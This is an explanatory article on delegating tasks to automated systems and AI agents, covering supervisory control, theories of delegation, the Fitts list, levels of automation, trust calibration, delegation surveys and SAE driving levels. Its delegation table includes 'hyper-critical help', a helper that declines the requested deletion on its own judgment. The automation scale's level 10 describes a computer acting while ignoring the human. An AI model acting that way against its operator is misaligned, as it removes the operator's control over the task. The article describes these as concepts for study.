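# Delegating tasks to automation and communicating operator intent to autonomous systems

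## What it means to delegate a task to a machine

Delegating a task to a machine means giving it the task and some authority to decide how to do it. People delegate to undersea robots that recover objects from the sea floor, to aircraft autopilots, and more recently to AI agents, which are systems built on an AI model that plan and act through software tools, for example by changing files and running commands. The person who directs and oversees such a system is its operator. The operator no longer controls each movement or command but still bears the consequences, which depend a good deal on what the operator asked for and how much freedom the machine had.

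Engineers have studied this arrangement since the 1960s under the name supervisory control.

### Supervisory control

The term "supervisory control" is based on an analogy with a supervisor and staff. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) describe a supervisor who gives general directives, which staff members translate into detailed actions. The staff then summarize what happened for the supervisor. In supervisory control, a computer does the staff's work.

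In the strict sense of the term, the computer also closes the control loop by reading its sensors, acting, then reading them again and correcting. The operator sets the starting conditions and adjusts them occasionally. In a looser sense, the computer only expands a command into detailed actions, without feedback. The operator may not know which is happening, because everything the operator sees and does passes through the computer.

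The operator's work falls into five roles, which form a cycle:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do and when it should stop, including the subgoals on the way.
2. Teaching, or instructing: putting the plan into a form the computer can execute.
3. Monitoring: watching the automatic work and making small adjustments while it continues.
4. Intervening: breaking into the automatic work to stop it, start something else or handle an emergency by hand.
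5. Learning: drawing from experience whatever would make the next plan better.

Adjustments during monitoring occur at very short intervals. An intervention leads to new instructions after a somewhat longer interval, and learning changes the plans only over long periods. The simplest case that Sheridan and Hennessy give is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. In a more elaborate case, Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes a supervisor who specifies goals and constraints, typically as rules of the form "if the sensors detect this pattern, take that action, otherwise do something else".

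The idea grew out of trouble with delayed signals. In the 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were studying mechanical arms that could work on the Moon or the ocean floor while their operators stayed somewhere safe. Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, put a delay between the operator's controls and the arm, and found that most people spontaneously adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy, in which they made a short movement, stopped until they could see its effect, and then moved again. This worked, but longer delays made the job take longer. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) then proposed, for work on the Moon and beyond, a remote unit with its own computer that would make limited decisions under supervision from Earth.

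McCandlish (1967), in *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, tested the scheme. Operators moved a pair of fingers on a screen to pick up a block and place it in a hole, and they could leave the delicate parts (grasping the block, finding the hole, setting the block down) to automatic routines. The supervised mode had some advantages when the task was hard to do by direct control. It also took more training, and it reduced the strain on the operator's perception more than it shortened the job. McCandlish also noted, on anecdotal evidence only, that operators wanted to see what the routines were doing to stay confident that they were working as intended.

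Delay is worse under water than the distances suggest, because a vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound. *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, by Verplank, assumes a signal time of one second each way, which corresponds to about 5,000 feet, and a channel that could carry at most one low-resolution picture every eight seconds. The vehicle would therefore receive the operator's first reaction to a view about ten seconds after the camera recorded it. In a simulation, operators could follow a ridge on the sea floor only at extremely slow speed, and needed about five minutes for half the test course. With a symbol on the screen that predicted the vehicle's current position, a typical run covered the whole course in three minutes. Verplank called the results preliminary, but concluded that manual control was not feasible in these conditions without such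 a display aid. Delay therefore did not strictly force operators to delegate, since a better display could also make control feasible. Verplank nonetheless expected the most productive approach to combine such displays with simple automatic control, such as control of depth and heading.

Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed the whole field in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's graded scales of machine autonomy back to their ten-level scale. By 1978, signal delay was no longer the only argument for supervisory control. Sheridan recalls in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that it also helped when signals arrived without delay, because a machine on the spot can react faster than a distant person when it is about to hit something or drop what it holds.

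### Tools, fixed functions and delegated tasks

An operator delegates a task to a machine by leaving some of the decisions to the machine. A mechanical arm that copies the movements of a hand is a tool, because the person using it makes every decision. A thermostat automates a fixed function. Its designer chose the rule and its owner chooses the temperature, so no decisions are left open.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argued that explaining what it means for software to act on someone's behalf requires a theory of delegation, and that autonomy should be based on different kinds and levels of delegation. A year later, in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, they defined a task as a pair, τ = (α, g), where α is an action and g is the resulting state of the world. Someone who delegates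 an action also delegates some result of it, and someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, possibly without knowing which.

In closed delegation, also called "pure executive" delegation, the machine receives a complete specification and only has to execute it. In open delegation, it receives an abstract action, or just the result to achieve, and has to find a plan, carry it out and perhaps choose between alternatives. The machine's discretion consists of the decisions passed to it in this way. An operator can also let the machine decide when to act, with an instruction such as "do this if the need arises", which requires it to recognize when the need has arisen.

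On this account, the border between a fixed function and a delegated task is gradual, because even a fully specified rule leaves some discretion if testing its condition is complicated. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind draw a more practical line in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) by setting aside jobs simple enough for a system subroutine. For all other tasks, they argue that splitting the task into parts is not enough, because delegation also assigns authority and responsibility and requires clarity of intent.

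Operators delegate openly partly to save effort. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress a different reason, which is that operators often lack the local, up-to-date knowledge needed to do the action well, and so cannot specify it in full. Open delegation brings some loss of obedience, because the more freedom a machine has to solve the problem its own way, the more likely it is to return something the operator did not expect.

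### Instruction and intent

An operator's intent is the outcome the operator wants and the limits the operator would insist on, stated or not. Suppose an operator at a software company tells an agent to delete the old test databases, which hold trial data so that programmers can try out changes without touching customer records. The instruction gives only an action and a target. The operator may want a smaller storage bill. The operator also assumes, without saying so because it seems obvious, that the agent must not delete anything a colleague still uses or the only copy of real customer records.

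An agent that follows the words of an instruction can still break a limit or miss the outcome the operator wants. "Old" could mean created long ago or not used recently, and "test" could refer to a database's name or its purpose. An agent that goes by names and creation dates may delete a three-year-old database that a colleague's programs read every night, which follows the words and lowers the bill but breaks a limit. If most of the cost comes from backup copies, an agent can also delete exactly what the operator named and barely change the bill. An agent might even serve the operator better by departing from the words and moving the databases to cheap storage. Tomašev and colleagues give deleting a database as an example of an irreversible task, though a backup, if there is one, would make a mistake less serious.

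Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five things a helper can do with a request, and all of them are possible with the databases.

| Kind of help | What the helper does | With the test databases |
|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the operator delegated | Deletes the databases that fit the words |
| Overhelp | More than the operator delegated, within the same plan | Deletes them and their leftover backups |
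| Critical help | Achieves the relevant result by a changed plan | Moves them to cheap storage |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Moves them, and sets up automatic archiving for future ones |
| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the operator overlooked, without doing the task or fully achieving its result | Deletes nothing, because the law may require the company to keep some of the data |

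The table is not a ranking, because the value of an action depends on what the operator wants. An operator who only wants a lower bill would be pleased to see the backups deleted, but one who was counting on them for recovery would be horrified. Falcone and Castelfranchi call such clashes collaborative conflicts because they come from the helper's willingness to help better, not from a rival goal. Their theory assumes the helper can recognise the operator's goals and reason about them, which is much of the difficulty with real systems.

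### How an AI agent works

An agent that receives the request about the databases works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, a coding agent made by the AI company OpenAI. The model at its centre takes in text and produces text. Tools are functions the model can call on, such as one that runs commands on a computer. Around both sits the harness, which Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines as the software scaffolding around a model, including the loop itself and the guardrails. (Anthropic is another AI company and makes the Claude models.)

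The loop runs as follows:

1. The harness assembles a prompt. It contains the operator's request, standing instructions, a list of the tools, and some facts about the surroundings, such as the current folder and the places where the agent may write.
2. The model answers with a request for a tool call, say a command that lists all databases.
3. The harness runs the command and adds the output to the prompt.
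4. The model receives the longer prompt and produces the next request, perhaps for the date when someone last used each database, and later for the deletions.
5. When the model produces a message for the operator instead of a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the operator. The message may be a report or a question.

Hundreds of tool calls can come before that message. The model accesses a database only by producing a request that the harness carries out, so the harness is a natural place to hold back a deletion until the operator has agreed to it.

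Apart from its training, the model has only the text in the prompt to work from. If nobody wrote down that a colleague's programs use one of the databases, the agent can find out only by running a command that happens to reveal it. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so on long jobs the Codex harness replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a certain length. A restriction that the operator mentioned at the start is lost if the shorter version omits it.

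The closing message is also different from the work. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the machine. An operator who reads only "I deleted the old test databases" sees the process through the computer, much as the supervisors of the 1980s did.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) adds a fourth part, the environment, to the model, harness and tools. The environment is where the agent runs and which files and systems it can reach. An agent that can reach only the test server cannot delete customer records held elsewhere, however badly it misreads the instruction.

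### Capability, autonomy and the word "operator"

An agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement, and treats it as something developers choose. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while one that can only call a calculator has high autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody watching. With the same model and tools, an agent could be designed to list the databases it proposes to delete and wait for an answer, or to delete them and report afterwards.

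Sheridan and Hennessy took a different view in 1984, writing that the intelligence of the staff determines how involved the supervisor has to be. The two views are compatible if capability determines how much an operator can sensibly leave to the machine, while developers and operators choose how much they actually leave. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability may influence autonomy.

The independence holds in only one direction, though. The harness can make an agent ask before every step without any skill from the model, but asking only when it should takes considerable skill. Anthropic distinguishes gaps an agent can fill by looking something up from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle, and describes telling them apart as an unsolved challenge. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks,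 which measure how well an agent does a task but not how much it involves the user.

The word "operator" has four different meanings in research, industry and law. In research on supervisory control, it means the human at the controls, although McCandlish already hoped in 1967 that this person could stop being an "operator" and become a "supervisor". In the document that sets out how Claude should behave, operators are those who build on Anthropic's programming interface, as distinct from end users. Rozenshtein (2026), in *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind*, describes them as businesses that deploy Claude. Feng and colleagues use the word for the user's role at the lowest of their five levels of autonomy, where the user does the long-term planning and the agent acts only on command, which is close to the opposite of delegation. The EU AI Act uses the word more broadly still, counting even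 an importer or distributor of an AI system as an operator (European Commission, *Article 3*).

From here on, "operator" means the person who directs and oversees an automated system, and "deployer" means a company that builds a product on an AI model.

### The steps of a handover

A handover spreads the supervisor's roles over a longer series of steps. For the test databases they would run like this:

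1. Decide what to delegate. The operator might hand over the search for unused databases and keep the deletion.
2. Choose how much control to keep. The agent could propose each deletion, or delete and report.
3. State the task. The operator says what counts as old and what to leave alone, in words or in some more formal way.
4. Deal with gaps in the instruction. The agent finds a database with no recorded owner, and has to ask, guess or skip it.
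5. Grant authority. Permissions settle which servers the agent can reach and whether it may delete anything there.
6. Supervise the work. People easily lose track of automatic work that they only watch.
7. Take control back if necessary. An operator who stops the agent halfway needs to know which databases have already gone.
8. Check the result. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities: the operator checks, the agent checks its own work, a third party does it, or nobody does.

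In practice, operators don't always follow these steps in order. An operator who finds at step 4 that a database has no owner may go back to step 3, or reconsider whether to delegate the deletion at all.

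## Deciding which tasks to hand over

The simplest way to choose what to delegate is to ask whether a person or a machine does each part of the job better. Ten psychologists advising the US board that planned new navigation equipment made this comparison for air traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Engineers still use their comparison, usually calling it the "Fitts list". It consists of eleven statements, which the table groups by kind of ability.

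| Ability | People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing and moving | Detecting faint light or sound; perceiving patterns | Responding quickly to signals; applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Memory | Storing a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Reasoning | Induction | Deduction, including computation |
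| Way of working | Improvising | Repeating a routine |
| Complicated situations | Exercising judgment | Doing many different things at once |

Fitts and colleagues admitted that the evidence behind these entries was uneven. They had measurements for speed, including a flight experiment in which pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented needed an average of 1.55 seconds after seeing their instruments to start levelling the aircraft. But their claims about behaviour under overload rested on little more than informed opinion, such as the belief that human switchboard operators would have put some calls through in disasters where automatic telephone exchanges failed completely.

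### What the Fitts list leaves out

Taken literally, the Fitts list is a rule for automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to people. Fitts and colleagues qualified this rule, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future". De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* as a good rough description of what engineers automate, but they concede that computers had by then overtaken people at chess and, in some circumstances, at recognizing faces. They still counted improvisation as a human role, though AI agents that plan their own steps now do some of it.

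Updating the list would not answer other objections, which concern the comparison itself. De Winter and Dodou quote an early critic, Jordan, who accepted in 1963 that the facts in every version of the list were correct. Jordan objected that engineers can compare a person with a machine only by describing the person's work in a machine's terms, and once they can do that well enough, they can build a machine to do the work. Engineers who use the method therefore tend to design people out of the system. De Winter and Dodou reply that the list included abilities, such as judgment, that nobody could describe mechanically. That reply is weaker now than it would have been in 1951. Fitts himself called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

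Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, objected to dividing work by "who does what". (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) They argued that automating one part of a person's work changes the rest, so people have to adapt their skills and routines. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, similarly concluded from the grounding of the ship Royal Majesty that automation comes with promises of quantitative gains, such as fewer errors and a lower workload, but also changes the kind of work the crew does.

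The test databases are a small example. An operator who cleans them up by hand looks into each one and gradually learns which teams use what. With an agent, the operator writes rules and reads a list of names. This is quicker, but operators learn to spot a wrong name on the list by doing the work by hand. Fitts and colleagues foresaw this kind of loss, warning that a pilot who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some skill in manual control.

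Dekker and Woods wanted designers to ask how people and automation can get along together. De Winter and Dodou answer that theories of this kind don't tell a designer whether to automate a particular function, and they are right that somebody still has to decide. But given Dekker and Woods's criticism, the operator should compare doing a job by hand with the new job that automation creates, which includes instructing the machine, checking its work and repairing its mistakes.

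### Properties of the task

Rankings of ability go out of date with each new model, but some properties of a task hardly depend on the machine. Deleting the only copy of a database, for example, is irreversible however good the agent is. Tomašev and colleagues list eleven properties that bear on delegation. Six mostly describe what the work involves: its complexity, duration, cost, required resources (including access to data), constraints, and contextuality (how much background information it needs and how sensitive that information is). The other five matter more in deciding whether to delegate at all.

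**Criticality** is how important a task is and how severe the consequences are if it goes wrong. Deleting an empty practice database by mistake does little harm, but deleting the payroll database the day before payday could leave a whole company unpaid.

**Uncertainty** covers ambiguity about the surroundings, the inputs and the chance of success. An agent has little to guess about a database with a named owner and a complete usage log. A database called "temp2", with no owner or log, could be rubbish or somebody's unfinished project. The two may be equally critical, but the agent is much more likely to be wrong about the second.

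**Verifiability** is how easily and reliably someone can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast mathematical proofs, which software can check, with open-ended research, for which the operator needs either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight. A single task can have some effects that are easy to check and others that are hard. After a database is deleted, an operator can confirm within seconds that it is gone, but may not find out that someone needed it until the end of the quarter, when a report that depends on it fails to run.

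**Reversibility** is how fully someone can undo a task's effects. Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an email, which nobody can take back, with drafting one. They want stricter limits on authority and liability for irreversible actions. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) likewise suggests delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorization for costly or irreversible ones. Operators can often make a task more reversible. If the agent switches the databases off and deletes them only after 90 days, most mistakes are easy to fix if someone notices them within that time. Mistakes found later, such as in the next annual audit, still can't be undone.

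**Subjectivity** is the extent to which success is a matter of preference. Tomašev and colleagues give the example "Design a compelling logo", which usually takes several rounds of feedback because the person who wants the logo has to keep saying what they like. "Delete every test database that nobody has opened for 180 days" is much less subjective, since it has either been done or not. "Get rid of the clutter" is more like the logo task because it depends on what the person considers clutter.

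The properties have no weights, so an operator cannot use the list to decide whether to hand over a task that is easy to check but critical, or harmless but vague. One way to combine the properties is to convert them into a single unit, such as time.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that cleaning up the databases by hand takes 120 minutes. To delegate the job, the operator spends 15 minutes specifying it and 20 minutes checking the result. There is also a 20% chance that the check reveals a mistake that takes 90 minutes to repair. All these numbers are illustrative. The expected cost of delegating is

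15 + 20 + (0.20 × 90) = 53 minutes,

which saves 67 minutes. Now add a 3% chance of an error that the check misses and that costs 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours, when it finally surfaces. The expected cost becomes

53 + (0.03 × 3,000) = 143 minutes,

and the operator should do the job by hand. The decision turns on an event that does not happen 97 times out of 100. It reverses when the chance of an unnoticed error passes about 2.2%, because 67 divided by 3,000 is 0.022.

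The properties of a task affect different parts of the total. A subjective task takes longer to specify, and when a task is hard to verify, checking takes longer or misses more errors. Uncertainty makes errors more likely, while criticality and irreversibility make them more harmful. A backup that reduced the 3,000 minutes to 300 would bring the total down to 62 minutes and make delegation worthwhile again. More checking could also help. If a 40-minute check reduced the chance of an unnoticed error to 1%, and each extra mistake it caught took 90 minutes to repair, the total would be about 105 minutes, which is only slightly better than working by hand.

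The calculation favors manual work because it assumes that the operator never makes the 3,000-minute error. If the operator has a 1% chance of making it, the manual job takes 150 minutes on average, slightly more than the 143 for delegating. A fair comparison needs error rates for people as well as for machines, and these are often missing. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 complaint that methods for dividing work between people and machines assumed that data on human performance would exist.

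Expected minutes also don't show whose time is lost. If the 50 hours fall on a colleague's team, an operator who counts only their own time still gets 53 minutes and delegates. An average is also a poor guide when a single loss would end the company. Tomašev and colleagues point out that rigorous monitoring of high-stakes work can make an AI agent more expensive than a human delegate.

### Trust, misuse and disuse

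In the example, the decision depends on whether an agent's chance of an unnoticed error is 1% or 3%. Few operators could say which, so in practice they rely on trust. They learn the rate slowly from experience, because an agent with a true rate of 3% has a 54% chance of completing 20 independent jobs without such an error, and when one does occur, the operator may not find out for months.

Much of this research uses Lee and See's (2004) definition of trust, which *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) summarizes as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust has three bases. Performance is how reliably the automation achieves the operator's goals, process is how it works inside, and purpose is what it is for and whether that fits what the operator wants. An operator might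 trust an agent because it has a track record of picking the right databases (performance), because it looks up the date of last use before proposing a deletion (process), or because its maker has no interest in selling more storage (purpose).

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can actually do. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two ways of getting this wrong, misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). With the numbers above, misuse occurs if the true chance of the serious error is 3% but the operator believes it is 1%. The operator delegates expecting the task to take 83 minutes on average, but it really takes 143, which is 23 more than working by hand. Disuse occurs if the true chance is 1% but the operator believes it is 3%. The operator then works by hand and takes 37 minutes longer,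 on average, than delegating would have. Disuse is harder to notice because nothing goes wrong.

Parasuraman and Riley also used the term "abuse" for designers or managers automating a function without regard for how it affects the people who work with it. Dekker and Woods's objection applies here, because an operator with perfectly calibrated trust may still have a badly designed job.

Calibration requires the operator to know how well the system performs or be able to find out. Tomašev and colleagues point out that the agent's own confidence is a poor substitute, because current models tend to be confident even when wrong. They also doubt that explanations are reliable enough to solve the problem. Operators must also judge their own ability, since the alternative to delegating is often to do the work themselves.

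### What people want to delegate

Which tasks people want to hand over is a separate question from which are worth handing over. Lubars and Tan surveyed people's preferences well before AI agents were in common use. They collected 100 tasks, from medical diagnosis to cleaning the house, and recruited US workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each respondent rated one task for difficulty, risk and trust in the AI. Half imagined doing the task themselves and also rated their motivation, while the other half imagined asking someone else to do it. All respondents then chose among four arrangements: no AI, a person leading with AI help, AI leading with human help, and full automation. After exclusions, 992 responses remained.

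Survey respondents most often chose to have a person lead with AI help, and no task had an average that rounded to full automation. The second result is less telling than it seems, because each version of the survey had only about five responses per task, so at least three of five people had to choose full automation for the average to round to it. Respondents also barely agreed with each other. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.06 when they imagined doing the task themselves and 0.17 when they imagined asking someone else. Breaking up with a romantic partner and cleaning the house were among the most contentious tasks.

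Lubars and Tan found that trust had the strongest correlation with people's willingness to delegate a task. People were less willing when they thought the task required social skills or creativity. Surprisingly, risk had no statistically significant correlation with willingness after Lubars and Tan corrected for the number of tests.

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) mainly asked how much of a task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Between April and July 2026, they surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. Each respondent saw nine of the 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, which gave 2,601 evaluations. Respondents answered the main question on a scale from "none" (0) to "the entire amount" (4).

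| Area | Average preference (0–4) | One of the five scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practicing a language |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting heating and lighting |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling unused subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing system logs for security threats |
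| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories or articles |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Finding ways to cope with stress |

Respondents wanted the AI to do the entire task in 15% of evaluations and none of it in 16%. Opinion was split in some areas, such as personal finance, which had the third-highest share of people who wanted to hand over everything (17%) and the second-highest share who wanted to hand over nothing (19%).

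Wheeler and colleagues then estimated how each factor related to these preferences with the others held constant. Each additional point of trust in the agent, on a five-point scale, was associated with wanting 0.47 points more automation. People who had already used AI for the task wanted 0.16 points more, and those who expected to save money also wanted more. Those who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted less. After these adjustments, preferences had no measurable relationship with privacy concerns or with how much the task affected the well-being of the respondent or people they cared about.

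In both surveys, people's wishes about what to delegate were much more closely related to trust than to stakes, whereas in the calculation above the stakes determined the answer. This contrast is real but easy to exaggerate, because people may trust an agent less when the stakes are high, and holding trust constant would then hide part of the effect of stakes. Neither survey asked respondents to rate how hard a mistake would be to detect or undo, so neither can show whether people consider verifiability and reversibility.

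Habit may also affect people's willingness to delegate. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) analysed US surveys from 2018 and 2020 and found that people who used ride-share apps, and so had already handed the driving to someone else, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. People were warier of technology that automated tasks they were used to doing themselves. These are correlations, like those in the other two surveys, and people who are comfortable delegating may be more likely to use ride-share apps.

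The respondents in Wheeler and colleagues' study judged imaginary agents, and most already liked AI. Their preferences might change after a bad experience. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it still did better than people. Parasuraman and Riley would call this disuse.

Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described, in their own words, how the AI should do the task. About 66% of the usable answers asked for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, with 26% asking for both. One person wanted an agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any of them. Wheeler and colleagues see a recurring preference for "bounded autonomy" in such answers, where the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the important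 decisions. The evidence that people want to keep those decisions is weaker, since only 9% of answers explicitly reserved the right to review, approve or override the AI's work. Some of the other respondents may have taken that right for granted, which is risky with an agent that has only its instructions to go by.

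## Choosing how much control to keep

An operator can delegate a task and still keep some of its decisions. The survey respondent with the appointments, for example, left the search to the agent but made the final choice. Engineers describe such arrangements with levels of automation, a scale from full human control to full machine control.

### The ten levels of 1978

The most influential scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report on undersea vehicles. Its best-known wording is the shorter version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The right-hand column below applies the scale to a decision about what to do with an unused database called "temp2".

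| Level | The computer... | With "temp2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no assistance: human must take all decisions and actions | The operator investigates and deletes it by hand |
| 2 | offers a complete set of decision/action alternatives | The agent lists the options: keep, shrink, archive, delete |
| 3 | narrows the selection down to a few | It lists only "archive" and "delete" |
| 4 | suggests one alternative | It suggests deletion, and the operator does the deleting |
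| 5 | executes that suggestion if the human approves | It deletes "temp2" once the operator agrees |
| 6 | allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution | It deletes "temp2" after 24 hours unless the operator objects |
| 7 | executes automatically, then necessarily informs the human | It deletes "temp2" and reports this |
| 8 | informs the human only if asked | It deletes "temp2" and answers if the operator asks |
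| 9 | informs the human only if it, the computer, decides to | It deletes "temp2" and reports this if it judges a report worthwhile |
| 10 | decides everything, acts autonomously, ignoring the human | It deals with "temp2" as it sees fit, whatever the operator wants |

Some steps between levels are larger than others. If an operator is on holiday and never answers, the system keeps "temp2" at level 5 but deletes it at level 6. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, when a deletion may already be permanent.

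The short version drops the original table's separate columns for what the human and the computer do at each level. Those columns used a few verbs, such as getting the options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the other party about it. A designer could see from them what work was left to the operator at each level, whereas the short version mostly describes what the computer does. The shortening also changed some levels. At level 1 in the 1978 table, the human makes every decision, then gives the job to the computer to carry out. An operator who picks the databases by hand and gives an agent a list of names to delete is therefore at level 1 of the original, but doesn't properly fit any level of the short version.

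Sheridan and Verplank meant their table of automation levels for a single elementary decision, but a real job contains many. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the descriptions more seriously than expected.

### A level for each stage of the task

The ten levels mainly describe who chooses an action and who carries it out. Before that, somebody has to find out what databases exist and work out which are in use. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages and gave each its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

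| Stage | Less automation | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | The agent lists every database with its owner and date of last use | It shows only the databases it considers relevant |
| Information analysis | It calculates how long each database has been idle | It combines age, size and use into one verdict, "safe to delete" |
| Decision and action selection | It offers the operator several options | It picks one |
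| Action implementation | The operator types each deletion command | The agent runs them all |

A system can have a high level at one stage and a low level at another. To choose the levels, a designer goes through these steps:

1. Identify the stages of the task that a machine could do.
2. Pick a provisional level for each stage.
3. Apply the primary criteria, which concern the people who will work with the system. They are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. Raise or lower the level if people would perform badly.
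4. Apply the secondary criteria, which include how reliable the automation is and how much a wrong decision or action would cost.
5. Repeat until the levels satisfy both sets of criteria.

The criteria usually leave a range of acceptable levels for each stage.

Suppose the operator first considers fully automating the database job. Automating the search saves most of the work, but the operator no longer learns which teams use what. The agent could therefore show the owner and date of last use beside each name, so that the operator sees some of the evidence as well as the conclusion. Choosing what to delete is riskier. If the agent has a 3% chance of making a serious error that nobody notices, and deletion is permanent, the secondary criteria favor level 5 or lower. If the agent switches the databases off for 90 days before deleting them, level 6 or 7 becomes reasonable. Running the approved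 deletions can be fully automatic, since an operator who types 60 commands by hand may well mistype one.

Parasuraman and colleagues call their model "an objective basis" for deciding how much to automate, which seems too strong. The criteria have no weights, so two careful designers could follow every step and choose different levels of automation. The primary criteria also require designers to forecast how people will perform at each level, and researchers disagree about how well the levels predict performance. The procedure is still useful as a list of things to consider, and it puts the effect on people before the reliability of the machine, whereas many engineers would start with reliability.

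A year earlier, Endsley and Kaber (1999) had proposed another ten-level scale in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Designers had traditionally given each task either to the person or to the machine, and Endsley and Kaber wanted to study intermediate levels that would keep the operator involved. They split a task into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, and assigned each function to the human, the computer or both. This distinguishes some arrangements that are easy to confuse. At the "decision support" level, the computer proposes options and the operator can add others, while in a "rigid system" the operator can choose only from the computer's options. If the database agent overlooks the largest unused database, the operator can add it to the list under decision support but not in a rigid system.

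### Conditions of use and the Waymo withdrawal

Unlike these scales, the levels of driving automation from SAE International, an engineering standards body, specify the circumstances in which a level applies, because a car that can drive itself on a dry motorway may not be able to in a snowy village. The current edition of the SAE standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), covers systems that do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. A chart from SAE (2022) shows what the person in the driver's seat must do at each level.

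| SAE level | What the feature does | Who watches the road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | The driver |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, constantly |
| 3 | Drives under limited conditions | The feature, but the driver must take over when it asks |
| 4 | Drives under limited conditions | The feature, which never requires anyone to take over |
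| 5 | Drives under all conditions | The feature |

The driver's job changes most between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 feature steers, brakes and accelerates, so the car may seem to drive itself, but the driver has to supervise it as closely as at level 1. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* explains that the levels describe features rather than whole vehicles, because a feature may be switched off or unavailable. The same car can be at level 2 on a motorway and level 0 in a car park.

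The "limited conditions" at levels 3 and 4 are called the operational design domain, meaning when and where a feature is designed to work. A domain may cover certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Levels 4 and 5 differ only in their domain.

Waymo's robotaxis, which carry passengers within set areas with nobody at the wheel, correspond to level 4. On November 5, 2026, three of them entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. On November 11, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo said that nobody was hurt in the construction zone and that its cars hit nothing.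 It also withdrew from freeways in its other markets. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo continued driverless rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel.

In SAE's terms, Waymo kept the same level of driving automation but narrowed the operational design domain. Narrowing the domain is often a better response to a failure than lowering the level everywhere, because it adds human supervision only where the system has performed badly.

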